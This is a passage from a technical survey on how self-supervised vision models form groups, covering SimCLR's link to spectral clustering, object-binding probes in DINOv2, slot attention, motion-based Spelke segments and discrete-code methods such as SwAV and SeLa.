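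SimCLR is equivalent to spectral clustering only under a broad definition, in which Tan and colleagues count any problem of the form tr(ZᵀLZ) plus a further term as spectral clustering. In the usual version, the columns of Z must have length one and be at right angles to each other, which is why the solution consists of eigenvectors, but SimCLR does not require this. In the four-image example, without links from an image to itself and with τ = 0.5, the loss is lowest whenever the dot product within pairs exceeds the one across pairs by 1.10. Dot products of 1 within pairs and −0.10 across pairs therefore give the same loss as 0.6 and −0.50. Both solutions give the same two groups, but a and b have identical embeddings only in the first. The theorem therefore explains why SimCLR embeddings tend to form clusters, but it does not show that they are eigenvectors.

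Yang (2026), in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, uses the same broad definition for UMAP, a popular program that turns embeddings into two-dimensional maps. The result is exact only if UMAP measures similarity with a Gaussian curve, and approximate for its default setting. (Yang credits the SimCLR theorem to HaoChen and colleagues, but it is the work of Tan and colleagues.)

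*I-Con* (Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account that covers more than 23 methods and makes the choice between groups and vectors explicit. Each method starts with the probability that item j is a neighbour of item i according to the data, and learns a second set of probabilities to match the first. If the learned probabilities depend on distances between vectors, the method produces an embedding, as SimCLR and CLIP do. If they are equal for all members of item i's cluster and zero for other items, it produces a partition, as k-means does with an extra penalty that forces each item into one cluster.

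### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

The losses above depend only on dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged, as in the earlier example of a beach and a street photo. In symbols, if R is a rotation, then RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(FR)(FR)ᵀ = FRRᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ

and F and FR have the same loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, state this for every unconstrained loss that depends only on similarities or distances between pairs.

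Rotating the four-image embedding by 45 degrees changes (1, 0.894) to (0.075, 1.340) and (1, −0.894) to (1.340, 0.075). This rotation makes the embedding easier to read because the first number is now high only for the street pair and the second only for the beach pair. K-means uses only distances, which rotation doesn't change, so it finds the same pairs in every version.

Two networks with the same training can differ in every coordinate and still agree on all the groups, which is the strongest formal argument for reading groups instead of coordinates. The argument also seems to hold well beyond SimCLR. *Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the spectral account to supervised learning and other methods. A 2025 dissertation with the same short title describes learning as recovering a space of functions, which does not determine the choice of axes.

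However, distances are not always fixed either. HaoChen and colleagues show that the best accuracy a linear probe can reach stays the same when an embedding is stretched or changed by any other reversible linear map. But stretching can change the clusters. Suppose an embedding's first number is 1 for beaches and −1 for streets, and its second is 0.5 for bright scenes and −0.5 for dark ones. K-means with two clusters then groups the noon beach with the sunset beach. If the second number is made four times as large, k-means groups the noon beach with the daytime street instead. A linear probe can reach the same accuracy on both versions, so good probe results do not guarantee a particular set of groups.

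The rotation argument fails when training favours particular axes. Wang and colleagues replaced all negative numbers in the embedding with zero. Most rotations would bring negative numbers back, so the network could no longer rotate the embedding freely. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, about 90% of the numbers for each image were then zero, and the images that most activated a given coordinate belonged to the same category more often than before. One drawback was that some coordinates were zero for every image, 86 out of 512 in one case.

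In Wang and colleagues' theory, each coordinate becomes a degree of membership in an underlying class. In the four-image example, image a comes from the beach photo with a probability of 0.947 and from the street photo with a probability of 0.053. Dividing both by √0.5 gives 1.340 and 0.075, the same numbers as in the rotated embedding. Wang and colleagues prove that the axes are fixed, apart from their order and scale, if every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. None of the four images belongs to only one class, so the axes in this example can still turn by about three degrees either way.

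Networks trained to output discrete codes also have preferred axes. So whether a coordinate can have a stable meaning depends on the loss and the network's design, and researchers have to check this in each case.

### What the last step discards

Computer scientists call the step from continuous numbers to definite groups rounding, and it discards a great deal of information. A partition into 25,000 clusters, the coarsest level that Siméoni and colleagues used, records at most 14.6 bits per photo. A DINOv3 embedding stored at 16-bit precision uses 16 bits for each of its 4,096 numbers.

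Grouping embeddings discards some information, including each image's degree of membership. If a fifth altered image showed only blue sky and was equally likely to come from either photo, its embedding would be (1, 0), halfway between the two pairs. K-means would have to put it with one pair, and someone looking at the resulting group could not tell that the choice was arbitrary.

A partition also leaves out the relations between groups. In the example, a's partner is c or d one time in ten, so the two groups are weakly connected, but a list of the groups does not record this. A list of many groups does not show that "beach" is closer to "harbour" than to "sofa" unless it includes the distances between cluster centres.

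The losses are most serious when the items form a continuum. Suppose six photos show a dog's head turning in equal steps from left profile to right profile, and each photo has a link of weight 1 to the one before and the one after. The second eigenvector of the Laplacian is proportional to

(0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71, −0.97)

These numbers change with the pose. Rounding them to two groups puts the first three photos in one and the last three in the other. The third and fourth photos end up in different groups even though they differ by only 0.52, less than the 0.71 between the first and third, which share a group. A person would probably recognise the groups as "facing left" and "facing right", and might not suspect that the model had represented a gradual turn. Grouping photos of a puppy growing up would hide the gradual change in the same way.

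Categories can also lie on a continuum. In *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, Li and Neuman (2025) object that HaoChen and colleagues treat categories as separate regions, whereas Huskies and Alaskan Malamutes may belong to one continuous range of dog images. They prove that, under certain conditions, the eigenvectors approach smooth functions along such a range as the amount of data grows. An embedding based on these eigenvectors would change gradually from one breed to the other, and k-means would create the sharp boundary between them.

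A boundary between groups is easier to justify where the range narrows. Li and Neuman simulated this with 4,000 points on a dumbbell, a shape with two wide ends and a thin neck. With suitable settings for the alterations and links, the first informative eigenvectors revealed the neck, so k-means could separate the two ends. The eigenvectors did not reveal the neck under the settings that correspond to the framework of HaoChen and colleagues. The position of a boundary can therefore depend on how strongly the program alters the images, as well as on the images themselves.

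### Do alterations connect images of the same category?

The four-image example recovers two individual photos, not a category. For beaches to form a group, altered images of different beach photos must be linked. HaoChen and colleagues allow photos in a category to be connected indirectly. Two very different French bulldogs, for example, can be connected through a series of other bulldogs, each similar to the next. If training brings linked images within a distance ε of each other, two images D links apart will be at most Dε apart.

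Their main theorem bounds the error of a linear probe by about α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithms. Here α is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when naming a photo's category from an altered copy. It is small if different categories rarely produce the same altered image. The number ρ measures how hard it is to divide the graph into k/2 pieces, where k is the length of the embedding. Each possible division is scored by its least isolated piece, the one with the largest share of its link weight leading outside, and ρ is the smallest such share across all divisions. In the four-image graph, ρ is 0.1 for two pieces but 0.55 for three, because a third piece has to break up a pair. The theorem covers probes, which use labels, and gives no guarantee for the groups that k-means would find.

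In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) tested the premise on CIFAR-10. They made 20 cropped copies of each photo and linked two photos if any copy of one was similar enough to any copy of the other.

| Size of crops, as a share of the photo | Links found | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Hardly any | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% within a category | 75% |
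| 1–3% | 87.6% between categories | 29% |

In a collection with ten equal categories, about 90% of random links would join different categories. The smallest crops therefore did little better than chance, while the middle setting strongly favoured links within a category. This supports the premise, but the test is partly circular because Zhang and colleagues measured similarity with the embeddings of a trained network, which may already place images of the same category close together.

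*Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) reports a related result for rotated images. Rotating images through all angles connected each class completely. When rotations were limited to 45 degrees in either direction, the links were too weak for the network to separate the three classes.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, raise the most serious objection. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 photos from the same category and trained a classifier to identify which photo an altered copy came from. With the standard SimCLR alterations, it was right on more than 99.5% of new copies. If copies of different photos are almost never the same, the graph splits into one small piece per photo, so ρ is close to zero and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

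They also prove that, without any overlap, the loss can be just as low for bad groups as for good ones. Suppose a network places beaches together and streets together, and the embeddings of photos 2 and 6 are then exchanged, along with those of all their altered copies. Every copy is still close to its partner, so the loss is unchanged, but a sunset beach is now among the streets. Repeating such exchanges can reduce a probe's accuracy to near chance.

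HaoChen and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They agree that a graph of the photos in a real training set would have almost no edges, and base their theorem on all the photos that could exist. A test with 5,000 photos can't rule out overlap in that much larger set. But nobody can observe the larger set, so the premise is difficult to test.

Real networks do learn useful groups, so something other than exact overlap must help. Saunshi and colleagues found that the design of the network matters. They added a few random-looking pixels to each image, which made its copies identifiable and removed all overlap between images. A vision transformer used these pixels to reach a low loss, but a probe on its embeddings then performed close to random guessing. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, did not use the pixels. Its loss was much higher, but its embeddings remained useful.

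This may reconcile the two CIFAR-10 results. Altered copies of two dog photos can differ in small details that a classifier can learn to detect, but a network that discards those details can still give the copies similar embeddings. If so, the groups depend on which details the network tends to discard as well as on what occurs together in the data. That weakens the idea that groups simply follow from the statistics of the environment.

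Captions and labels supplied by people can also link images that alterations do not. Tan and colleagues extend their theorem to CLIP, using a graph that connects images to their captions. Ten photos captioned "dog" are connected through that caption, however different they look. This fits the earlier example of CLIP's pattern for accidents. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2023) also treat category labels as extra links between images that share a label. They prove that correct labels for some of the images improve the error guarantee, whereas labels with random errors help little.

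## Objects as groups of image patches

Objects are a hard test for grouping because patches of the same object also tend to be near each other, look similar and belong to the same category. A method that tracks only one of these relations will therefore often appear to find objects. Two test cases separate these relations. One is a pair of identical red cars, A and B, parked bumper to bumper, and the other is a mug with a handle, standing on a table.

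| Two patches | Near each other | Similar in appearance | Same category | Same object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel and rear window of car A | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Left headlights of cars A and B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rear bumper of car A and front bumper of car B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handle and body of the mug | Yes | Yes | Depends on the list of categories | Yes |
| Base of the mug and the table under it | Yes | No | No | No |

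The bumpers are the hardest pair because everything matches except the object itself. The 2015 patch network, which relied heavily on matching colours, would probably have grouped them. The mug is difficult partly because of convention, since a person could reasonably call the handle an object or part of one.

### Reading "same object" from two embeddings

Li and colleagues looked for this fourth relation in the embeddings of pretrained vision transformers. Their probe, IsSameObject, takes the embeddings x and y of two patches in the same photo and computes

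P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where σ is the logistic function, W is a table of learned weights and b is a learned number. The expression xᵀWy multiplies each number in x by each number in y, and W determines how much each product counts. This makes the probe quadratic.

A simpler, linear probe would score x and y separately and add the scores. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for patches of car A and −1 for patches of car B. Adding this number for two patches gives +2 if both are from car A, −2 if both are from car B, and 0 if there is one from each. No single threshold separates 0 from both +2 and −2. Multiplying the numbers instead gives +1 for patches of the same car and −1 for patches of different cars, so a threshold at zero is enough. Vision transformers also use such products in attention, the step in which a layer sets how much each patch's vector draws on every other patch's,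 so information in this form is available to the network too.

Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a collection of photos in which people have outlined the objects. The quadratic probe clearly outperformed the linear one. It also outperformed a version that multiplied only matching coordinates (the first number of x by the first of y, and so on), so the information is spread over many coordinates. The results reported earlier, 90.2% on DINOv2 (the Large version) and 76.3% on MAE, came from the quadratic probe, which reached 82.9% on CLIP. A single threshold on the distance between two embeddings reached 77.2%, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different", so general similarity explains only a small part of the DINOv2 result.

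Category doesn't explain the quadratic probe's accuracy either, since a probe that first assigned each patch a category and then compared the categories was less accurate. A probe that first assigned each patch to a numbered object was also less accurate. Li and colleagues attribute this second result to the information that a discrete assignment discards, the same loss that rounding causes in clustering. Part of the gap may arise because the numbered-object probe had to choose among ten numbers that have no consistent meaning across photos, which is harder to learn than whether two patches match.

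### Two identical cars inside the network

Li and colleagues made a test picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They applied the probe at successive layers of the 24-layer DINOv2-Large. In the early layers, patches matched others with a similar surface, such as the red of the boat's hull. In the middle layers, they matched patches of their own object. Towards the end, they matched by category, and in the last layer the probe gave many pairs of patches from the two identical cars a score close to 1.

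The network seems to tell the cars apart by their position. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches have identical pixels, attention can treat them differently only because of the position codes that the network adds at the start. Without those codes, even the patches' surroundings would not distinguish them, since both patches would draw on the same vectors in the same proportions. They also trained a probe to predict each patch's coordinates from its embedding, and the probe's error rose markedly at layer 21. The network apparently stops keeping precise positions at about the stage where it stops telling the cars apart.

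This was one constructed picture, but the argument about position is general. Only location distinguishes two identical cars, so a representation that drops location can encode that something is a car but not which car it is.

### Decodable, but not yet a group

The accuracy of 90.2% depends on human labels. DINOv2 learned without labels, but the probe learned from outlines that people drew which differences between patches to count and which to ignore. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the probe's matrix W has about a million entries. If ADE20K had outlined every handle separately from its mug, a probe trained on the same embeddings might have separated them. The result shows that the structure can be decoded from the embeddings, but the network itself doesn't output objects that a person could look at.

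A probe's pairwise predictions also may not form consistent groups. A probe can link patch 1 to patch 2 and patch 2 to patch 3, but not patch 1 to patch 3. Deciding whether the three belong together then requires another rule.

Li and colleagues separately tested whether the network uses the information. They ran an ablation, an experiment that damages one component to see what depends on it. At layer 18, they used W to isolate the part of each embedding that the probe relies on, and shuffled this part among the patches of the same photo. They then retrained simple predictors for two tasks.

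| | Original | Fully shuffled | Replaced by the object's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling each pixel's category (overlap with human labels, %) | 44.1 | 39.2 | 43.6 |
| Separating individual objects (overlap, %) | 35.1 | 28.2 | 37.0 |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.675 | not measured |

Shuffling lowered the score on the second task by a fifth and on the first by only a ninth. In the last column, Li and colleagues used the human outlines to give every patch of an object the same average value. This helped only with separating individuals, as expected if the component encodes individual objects. The increase in training loss suggests that the component also helps with the task DINOv2 originally learned. However, shuffling any sizeable part of an embedding would probably do some harm, and the published results include no comparison with another part of the same size. Li and colleagues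 say they have not established a causal link between the signal and performance on other tasks.

### How the signal fades with distance

An average over all pairs can hide a dependence on distance, since two random patches of the same object are usually close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Mayank Singal trained similar probes and measured how often they link two patches of the same object at a distance of d patches. The probability fits the curve

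P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here a is the size of the part that fades with distance, λ is the distance over which that part shrinks to 37% of its value, and c is a constant floor. For DINOv3 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with outlined objects, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The fitted curve explained 97% of the variation, with c ≈ 0.43 and λ ≈ 5.5, so the fading part halves about every four patches. Because the floor is below one half, the probe is more likely to miss the link between two distant patches of an object than to find it.

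Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. These figures exclude pairs from different objects, so they are not comparable with the 90.2% above. Accuracy fell mainly because large objects contain more distant pairs, not because of size itself. On ADE20K, pairs three to six patches apart had a probability of 0.66 or 0.67 in both small and large objects.

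Singal concedes that some decay is expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features and any probe will detect this. The exact value of λ also varies with the probe and the way distances are binned. The floor is more informative and appears to reflect category. When two patches came from different objects, the probes were 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to reject the pair if the objects belonged to the same category. A simple threshold on similarity showed a gap of only 5 or 6 points. On COCO, among objects of fewer than 24 patches, the gap was 27.8 points. Cars A and B are therefore most likely to merge when they are small in the picture, even though the signal is otherwise best for small objects.

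For the mug, by contrast, a patch on a part, such as the handle, matched a patch on the whole as often as two patches of the whole matched each other. This is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the probe had learned from outlines of complete objects, and the people who drew those outlines had already decided that a handle belongs to its mug.

### What this means for adjacency

The 2015 method used nearness, C, as a proxy for belonging to the same object, Q. DINOv3 was not trained this way, but a probe still recovers roughly nearness plus category from it. Nearness is therefore a good proxy for small objects and short distances, but it predictably fails to group the two ends of a long lorry, which are too far apart, and wrongly groups the touching bumpers of two cars, which are close together and in the same category.

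Clustering can repair the first error. Each patch of the lorry has a strong link to its neighbours, so a method that follows chains of links can connect the ends through the middle. But the same method also links car A to car B through their bumpers. To separate the cars, it needs evidence of a boundary, which neither nearness nor category provides.

### Segments from a graph of patches

The most direct way to turn embeddings into explicit groups is to repeat the 2015 procedure with better affinities. TokenCut, which Siméoni and colleagues used to test DINOv3, links a photo's patches into a graph according to how similar their embeddings are, then divides the graph into object and background. With DINOv3's features, it correctly located an object in 69.5% of the photos in Pascal VOC 2012 and in 55.1% of a set of about 20,000 COCO photos, which tend to be more crowded. A location conventionally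 counts as correct if the box around the region overlaps the box around a labelled object by at least half.

This finds one object per photo. CutLER, a later method, repeats the cut to find several, then trains a segmentation network for multiple rounds on these automatic outlines instead of human ones. UnSAM starts with CutLER's objects and finds parts within them by merging similar patches at several thresholds. Both methods use features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

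*Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods with SAM (Segment Anything), a supervised model trained on more than a billion masks on 11 million images. The measure is average recall, the share of reference regions that some prediction matches, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match. People outlined the reference regions in COCO and PACO, but SAM generated those in SA-1B, which probably raises SAM's score in that column.

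| Average recall (%) | COCO objects | SA-1B, all regions | PACO, object parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutLER | 28.1 | 17.0 | 8.9 |
| UnSAM | 42.0 | 44.8 | 29.7 |
| SAM (supervised) | 49.6 | 60.8 | 18.1 |

On COCO, UnSAM reaches 85% of SAM's recall without human outlines, and it finds more of the labelled parts than SAM. Hümmer and colleagues' method scores about the same as UnSAM on COCO, at 42.2%, and somewhat higher on data that include regions such as sky and road. However, its features come from a text-to-image model trained with captions, so it is a weaker test of what can be learned from images alone.

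Wrong regions carry no penalty, as with the object proposals of 2015. Each method may submit up to 1,000 regions per photo, so a person would have to search for the right ones.

The two cars also remain a problem. *VVitCutLER* (2026), which extends this approach to video, reports that objects can still merge into one when they come very close together or look alike.

### Slots that compete for patches

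Slot attention produces only a handful of groups. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced it as a module that sorts the patches or other local features of an image into K "slots". Each slot is a vector that is meant to describe one object. The module works as follows:

1. It fills the K slots with random numbers.
2. It gives every patch i and slot j a score, Mᵢⱼ, which is the dot product of the two vectors after each has passed through a learned matrix, divided by the square root of their length.
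3. It converts each patch's scores into shares, aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over the slots. Each patch's shares add up to 1.
4. For each slot, it averages the patches, weighted by their shares in that slot.
5. A small network combines this average with the slot's previous vector to give the new one.

Steps 2 to 5 run three times. Step 3 makes the slots compete for patches. If a patch scores 2 for one slot and 0 for another, its shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first score rises to 4, the other slot's share falls to 0.02 although its score has not changed. Ordinary attention normalises over the patches rather than the slots, so several slots could attend to the same object. Locatello and colleagues compare this to k-means with soft assignments, in which the slots are the centres and the network learns how to measure similarity and move the centres.

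Training needs no labels. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the slots alone, with each slot supplying one picture and a mask showing where that picture applies. Because there are few slots, reconstruction is more efficient when each one represents a coherent part of the image. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, the resulting groups scored 98.8% on a measure of agreement with the true objects.

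Everyday photos are much harder. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler et al., 2026) reports a score of 17.2% on COCO for the original module, using the same best-overlap measure as for the 2015 proposals. Having the slots reconstruct a pretrained DINO model's embeddings instead of pixels improved the results. *MUFASA* also combines slots from four layers of the network, which raised the score to 34.8% on COCO and 51.3% on Pascal VOC, where photos contain fewer objects. These scores are modest, but the COCO model produces only seven groups per photo, so a person can look at all of them.

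When Bock and colleagues merged the human outlines of all objects in a category, so that two cars counted as one region, the COCO score rose from 34.8% to 45.5%. Larger regions may be easier to match, which could account for some of the increase. But they also observe that slots tend to group several members of a category, such as people, so two cars would probably share a slot. They describe this grouping as a general problem with such models.

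The number of slots matters too, and a person has to choose it. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) increased it from 7 to 35 in a slot model built on DINOv2, and the best overlap on COCO fell from 28.0% to 22.9%. They also built two models with separate levels for objects and parts, which the mug seems to require. These models located only about 2% of the parts that people had labelled. When a model found both a part and its object, it nearly always connected them correctly, but this happened for fewer than 1% of labelled parts. They point out that the training task does not determine the level of detail, since a model can reconstruct a chair as one object or as a back, a seat and legs.

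### Does an explicit slot beat the embedding?

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) compared slots with the patch embeddings they come from, using pairs of patches from 500 COCO photos. For the slot models, two patches counted as the same object if they fell into the same slot. The IsSameObject probe on plain DINOv2 embeddings separated both small and large objects better than any of the slot models. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from human outlines and the slots did not. Still, the result suggests that slots fail to capture some of the object structure in the embeddings.

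Dey and colleagues also connected both representations to language models and asked them questions about images. On RefCOCO, which requires finding the object that a phrase describes, one language model scored 67.4% with DINOv2's patch embeddings and 45.1% with the slots of FT-DINO, the best slot model on this task.

A further experiment helps explain the loss. Dey and colleagues kept FT-DINO's groups but replaced each slot vector with the average of the group's patch embeddings. A probe's accuracy at naming the object's category then rose from 49.1% to 61.2% with seven slots, and from 68.9% to 77.7% with 144 slots. A second slot model, DINOSAURv2, showed no such difference, so the loss is not inevitable. The groups can be useful even when the slot vectors are poor, and a system can keep the masks for people to inspect and the original embeddings for computation.

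### Objects as things that move together

All the methods so far work from still images, which may show no visible boundary between cars A and B. Pushing one car would show which parts of the image belong to it. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. A Spelke segment is a region of an image that would move together if something pushed it. The paper takes the idea from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose work showed that infants divide the world into units that move as wholes.

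Venkatesh and colleagues' model, SpelkeNet, learned from a large collection of videos to predict optical flow, the direction and distance that each point moves between two frames. Given a still photo, it first estimates which regions could move. The researchers then apply a "virtual poke" by adding a small arrow at one point and specifying that the camera is still, and the model predicts the motion everywhere else. They repeat this for eight directions, with three predictions for each, because a push can have more than one plausible result. For example, a tug on a person's hand may move only the hand or the whole person.

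Each point u in the photo then receives the score

score(u) = average over pokes of (poke · predicted motion at u)

Suppose the pokes push the mug right, left, up and down by one unit. A point on the handle moves 0.9 units in the direction of each poke, so its score is 0.9. If the model moves a nearby spoon 0.9 units to the right every time, the spoon scores 0.9, −0.9, 0 and 0, which average to zero. An automatic threshold then picks out the high-scoring region as the segment. The handle belongs to the mug's segment because the two move together, while car B should stay out of car A's segment because pushing A need not move B.

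To find all the segments in a photo, the program simulates poking it at many points and records the predicted motion of every pixel. The affinity of two pixels is the dot product of their motions, and a clustering procedure uses these affinities to group the pixels into segments. The 2015 design worked the same way, but based affinity on co-occurrence instead of predicted motion.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared SpelkeNet with SAM 2, the successor to SAM, on SpelkeBench, a set of 500 photos with labelled Spelke segments.

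| | SpelkeNet | SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One point given per object: mean overlap | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| No points given: mean overlap | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| No points given: recall | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| No points given: precision | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| No points given: F1 (balance of precision and recall) | 0.38 | 0.17 |

When someone indicates an object, SpelkeNet segments it better than SAM 2 does. When no one does, SAM 2 finds more of the labelled segments and outlines them more closely, but only about one in nine of its regions matches a labelled segment, compared with one in three for SpelkeNet. A person checking SAM 2's output would mostly see logos, shadows and parts of objects.

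The benchmark partly favours SpelkeNet by design. Venkatesh and colleagues built it from existing labels, keeping only things that move independently, whereas SAM 2 was built for a different purpose. Their test on image editing depends less on that definition. A program receives a photo and an instruction to move an object, and its edited picture is compared with a real photo taken after the move. The edited object overlapped its true new position by 0.78 on average with SpelkeNet's segments and by 0.63 with SAM's. SpelkeNet's segments also gave better results with three other editing programs.

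Objects defined by motion can overlap, so they do not always form a partition. When Venkatesh and colleagues poked the bottom object in a stack, the segment included everything resting on it. Poking a tray would therefore group it with the mug it carries, but poking the mug would leave the tray out. Both groupings correctly describe what would move, and a person could check either one by pushing the tray or the mug. The SpelkeBench labels rest on people's judgement of what would move in a photo, and nobody checked them by pushing the objects.

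## Discrete codes and sparse features

Slots and segments divide a single photo, so they can outline the dog in photo 4 and the dog in photo 9 but don't connect the two. Groups that span a collection need units with the same meaning in every photo, such as a numbered cluster, a bit that is on or off, or a feature that is active for only some photos. Researchers either train a network to output such units or extract them from the embeddings of a network that is already trained.

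### Networks that predict their own clusters

An early method of the first type was DeepCluster, which Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) presented in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*. K-means divides the embeddings of all the training images into clusters, and the network then learns to predict each image's cluster number from altered copies of the image, as if the number were a human label. After each pass through the 1.3 million images, k-means runs again on the new embeddings.

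The first clusters come from an untrained network, but they are still useful because even a network with random parameters preserves some information about its input. A classifier using the output of such a network correctly classified 12% of ImageNet photos, against 0.1% by chance. Training the network to predict the clusters strengthens this signal. Caron and colleagues also removed colour from the images, because the first layer of a network trained on colour images learned mostly to detect colours. The 2015 patch network had also relied on colour.

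The network can satisfy both steps without learning anything. If it gives every image the same embedding, all the images fall into one cluster, which it can predict perfectly. Researchers call this collapse. DeepCluster avoids it by splitting a non-empty cluster to refill an empty one, and by training on images from all clusters equally often so that the network can't do well by always predicting the largest cluster.

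Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, replaced these fixes with a rule that every cluster must contain the same number of images. Their method, SeLa, uses a single loss for both steps:

E = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the cluster assigned to image i, and p is the probability that the network gives to that cluster. Suppose there are two clusters and four images, and the network gives cluster 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Without the rule, all four images go to cluster 1, and the total loss is 1.20. With the rule, two images have to go to cluster 2. Moving the last two gives the lowest total loss, 2.45, and the next round of training then trains the network to distinguish the two pairs. For millions of images, SeLa finds an approximate solution with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which alternately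 rescales the rows and columns of the table of probabilities until all images have equal total weight and all clusters have equal total weight.

Asano and colleagues justify the rule by showing that equal clusters carry the most information about which image is which, but this result doesn't depend on what the images show. Cluster sizes may differ by one when the images don't divide evenly, so if the ten example photos are split into three clusters, each must have three or four photos. The rule therefore allows the partition by subject, {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 8, 9, 10}, but forbids the equally sensible partition by place, which has groups of four, four and two.

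Forcing the cluster sizes seems to do little harm to the embeddings. Asano and colleagues removed 10% of the photos in one CIFAR-10 category, 20% in the next and so on, and the accuracy of a probe fell only from 79.8% to 77.2%. But they used 128 clusters for ten categories, so a large category could fill more clusters than a small one. In the full collection, each cluster holds about 390 photos and each category needs about thirteen clusters. The test doesn't show that the boundaries between those thirteen clusters mean anything.

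SeLa can also learn ten partitions at once, on the reasoning that the same photos can be grouped equally well by colour, size or viewpoint. This improved the embeddings. Training a new network only to predict the final cluster numbers produced embeddings that were almost as good, with 46.5% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 46.7% for the network that had produced the clusters.

DeepCluster and SeLa have to process the whole collection before they can update the clusters. SwAV, which Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, works on one batch of images at a time. It has about 3,000 learned vectors called prototypes, which act as cluster centres. For two altered copies of a photo, with embeddings z₁ and z₂ and cluster assignments q₁ and q₂, the loss is

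L = ℓ(z₁, q₂) + ℓ(z₂, q₁)

where ℓ measures how badly one copy's embedding predicts the other copy's assignment. SwAV balances the assignments within each batch. In a batch of 4,096 images, each prototype receives the weight of about 1.4 images, so forty dog photos have to spread over at least thirty prototypes, even if they all show the same breed. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) kept this uniform split for uncurated images, where there is even less reason to expect groups of equal size.

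SwAV's assignments are also soft, so an image can belong partly to several prototypes. Rounding each assignment to a single prototype gave worse results. The clusters therefore serve mainly for training, and people use the continuous embedding afterwards.

### Images as messages of bits

A recent method replaces the single cluster with many yes/no units. In *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to predict a message of 256 bits that a teacher network, set up as in DINOv2, computes from a different altered copy of the same photo. Each network has a main part, which produces an embedding, and a small "head", which turns the embedding into 256 probabilities. The teacher's bit t is 1 if its probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If p is the student's probability for that bit, the loss is

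L = −Σ [t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

summed over the 256 bits, and then again with the two copies exchanged. This is the logistic loss of the 2015 method, applied to each bit.

Collapse is possible here too, because a teacher that outputs the same message for every photo is easy to predict. Zaher and colleagues prevent it with a coding-rate term, which training makes as large as possible:

R = ½ log det(I + (B/ε²)A)

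B is the number of bits, ε is a constant, and A is a table of how the student's outputs vary together across photos. A is computed from the outputs before they become probabilities, with each photo's outputs scaled to length one. If the outputs never vary, R is zero. Suppose two outputs have a total variance of 1, and B/ε² is 10. If all the variance lies in one direction, the determinant is 11 × 1 = 11. If it is spread evenly over two directions, the determinant is 6 × 6 = 36. R therefore rewards outputs that vary in many different ways, without fixing how many photos turn on each bit.

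Rotating the outputs leaves R unchanged but changes the loss for individual bits, so the method has preferred axes. Comparing bits one at a time also improves retrieval of photos from the same category. When Zaher and colleagues instead compared whole messages by the angle between them, average precision fell from 43.4 to 36.3.

They compared two versions of the method with DINO and with SimDINO, a simplified DINO that uses the coding-rate term but matches continuous vectors. One version of the method keeps the same head throughout, and the other replaces it with a new random one every ten passes through the data. All four scores come from the continuous embeddings.

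| Test of the embedding (%) | DINO | SimDINO | Bits, same head | Bits, new heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval on ImageNet | 35.7 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 50.6 |
| Probe on ImageNet | 76.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Probe on types of food | 75.6 | 75.8 | 81.5 | 74.8 |
| Probe on plant and animal species | 36.6 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 29.7 |

Training on bits improved the embeddings on ImageNet, especially for retrieval. On unfamiliar, fine-grained categories, the version with new heads initially did worse than the continuous methods. After all the models trained further on unlabelled images from those categories, it overtook the continuous methods and came close to the version with the same head.

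The codes themselves lose some accuracy. Retrieval with the 256 bits scores 47.6, compared with 50.6 for the embedding, which has 768 numbers and takes 48 times as much space at 16-bit precision. Retrieval with only 32 of the bits scores 40.4, which is still higher than the score for SimDINO's full embedding.

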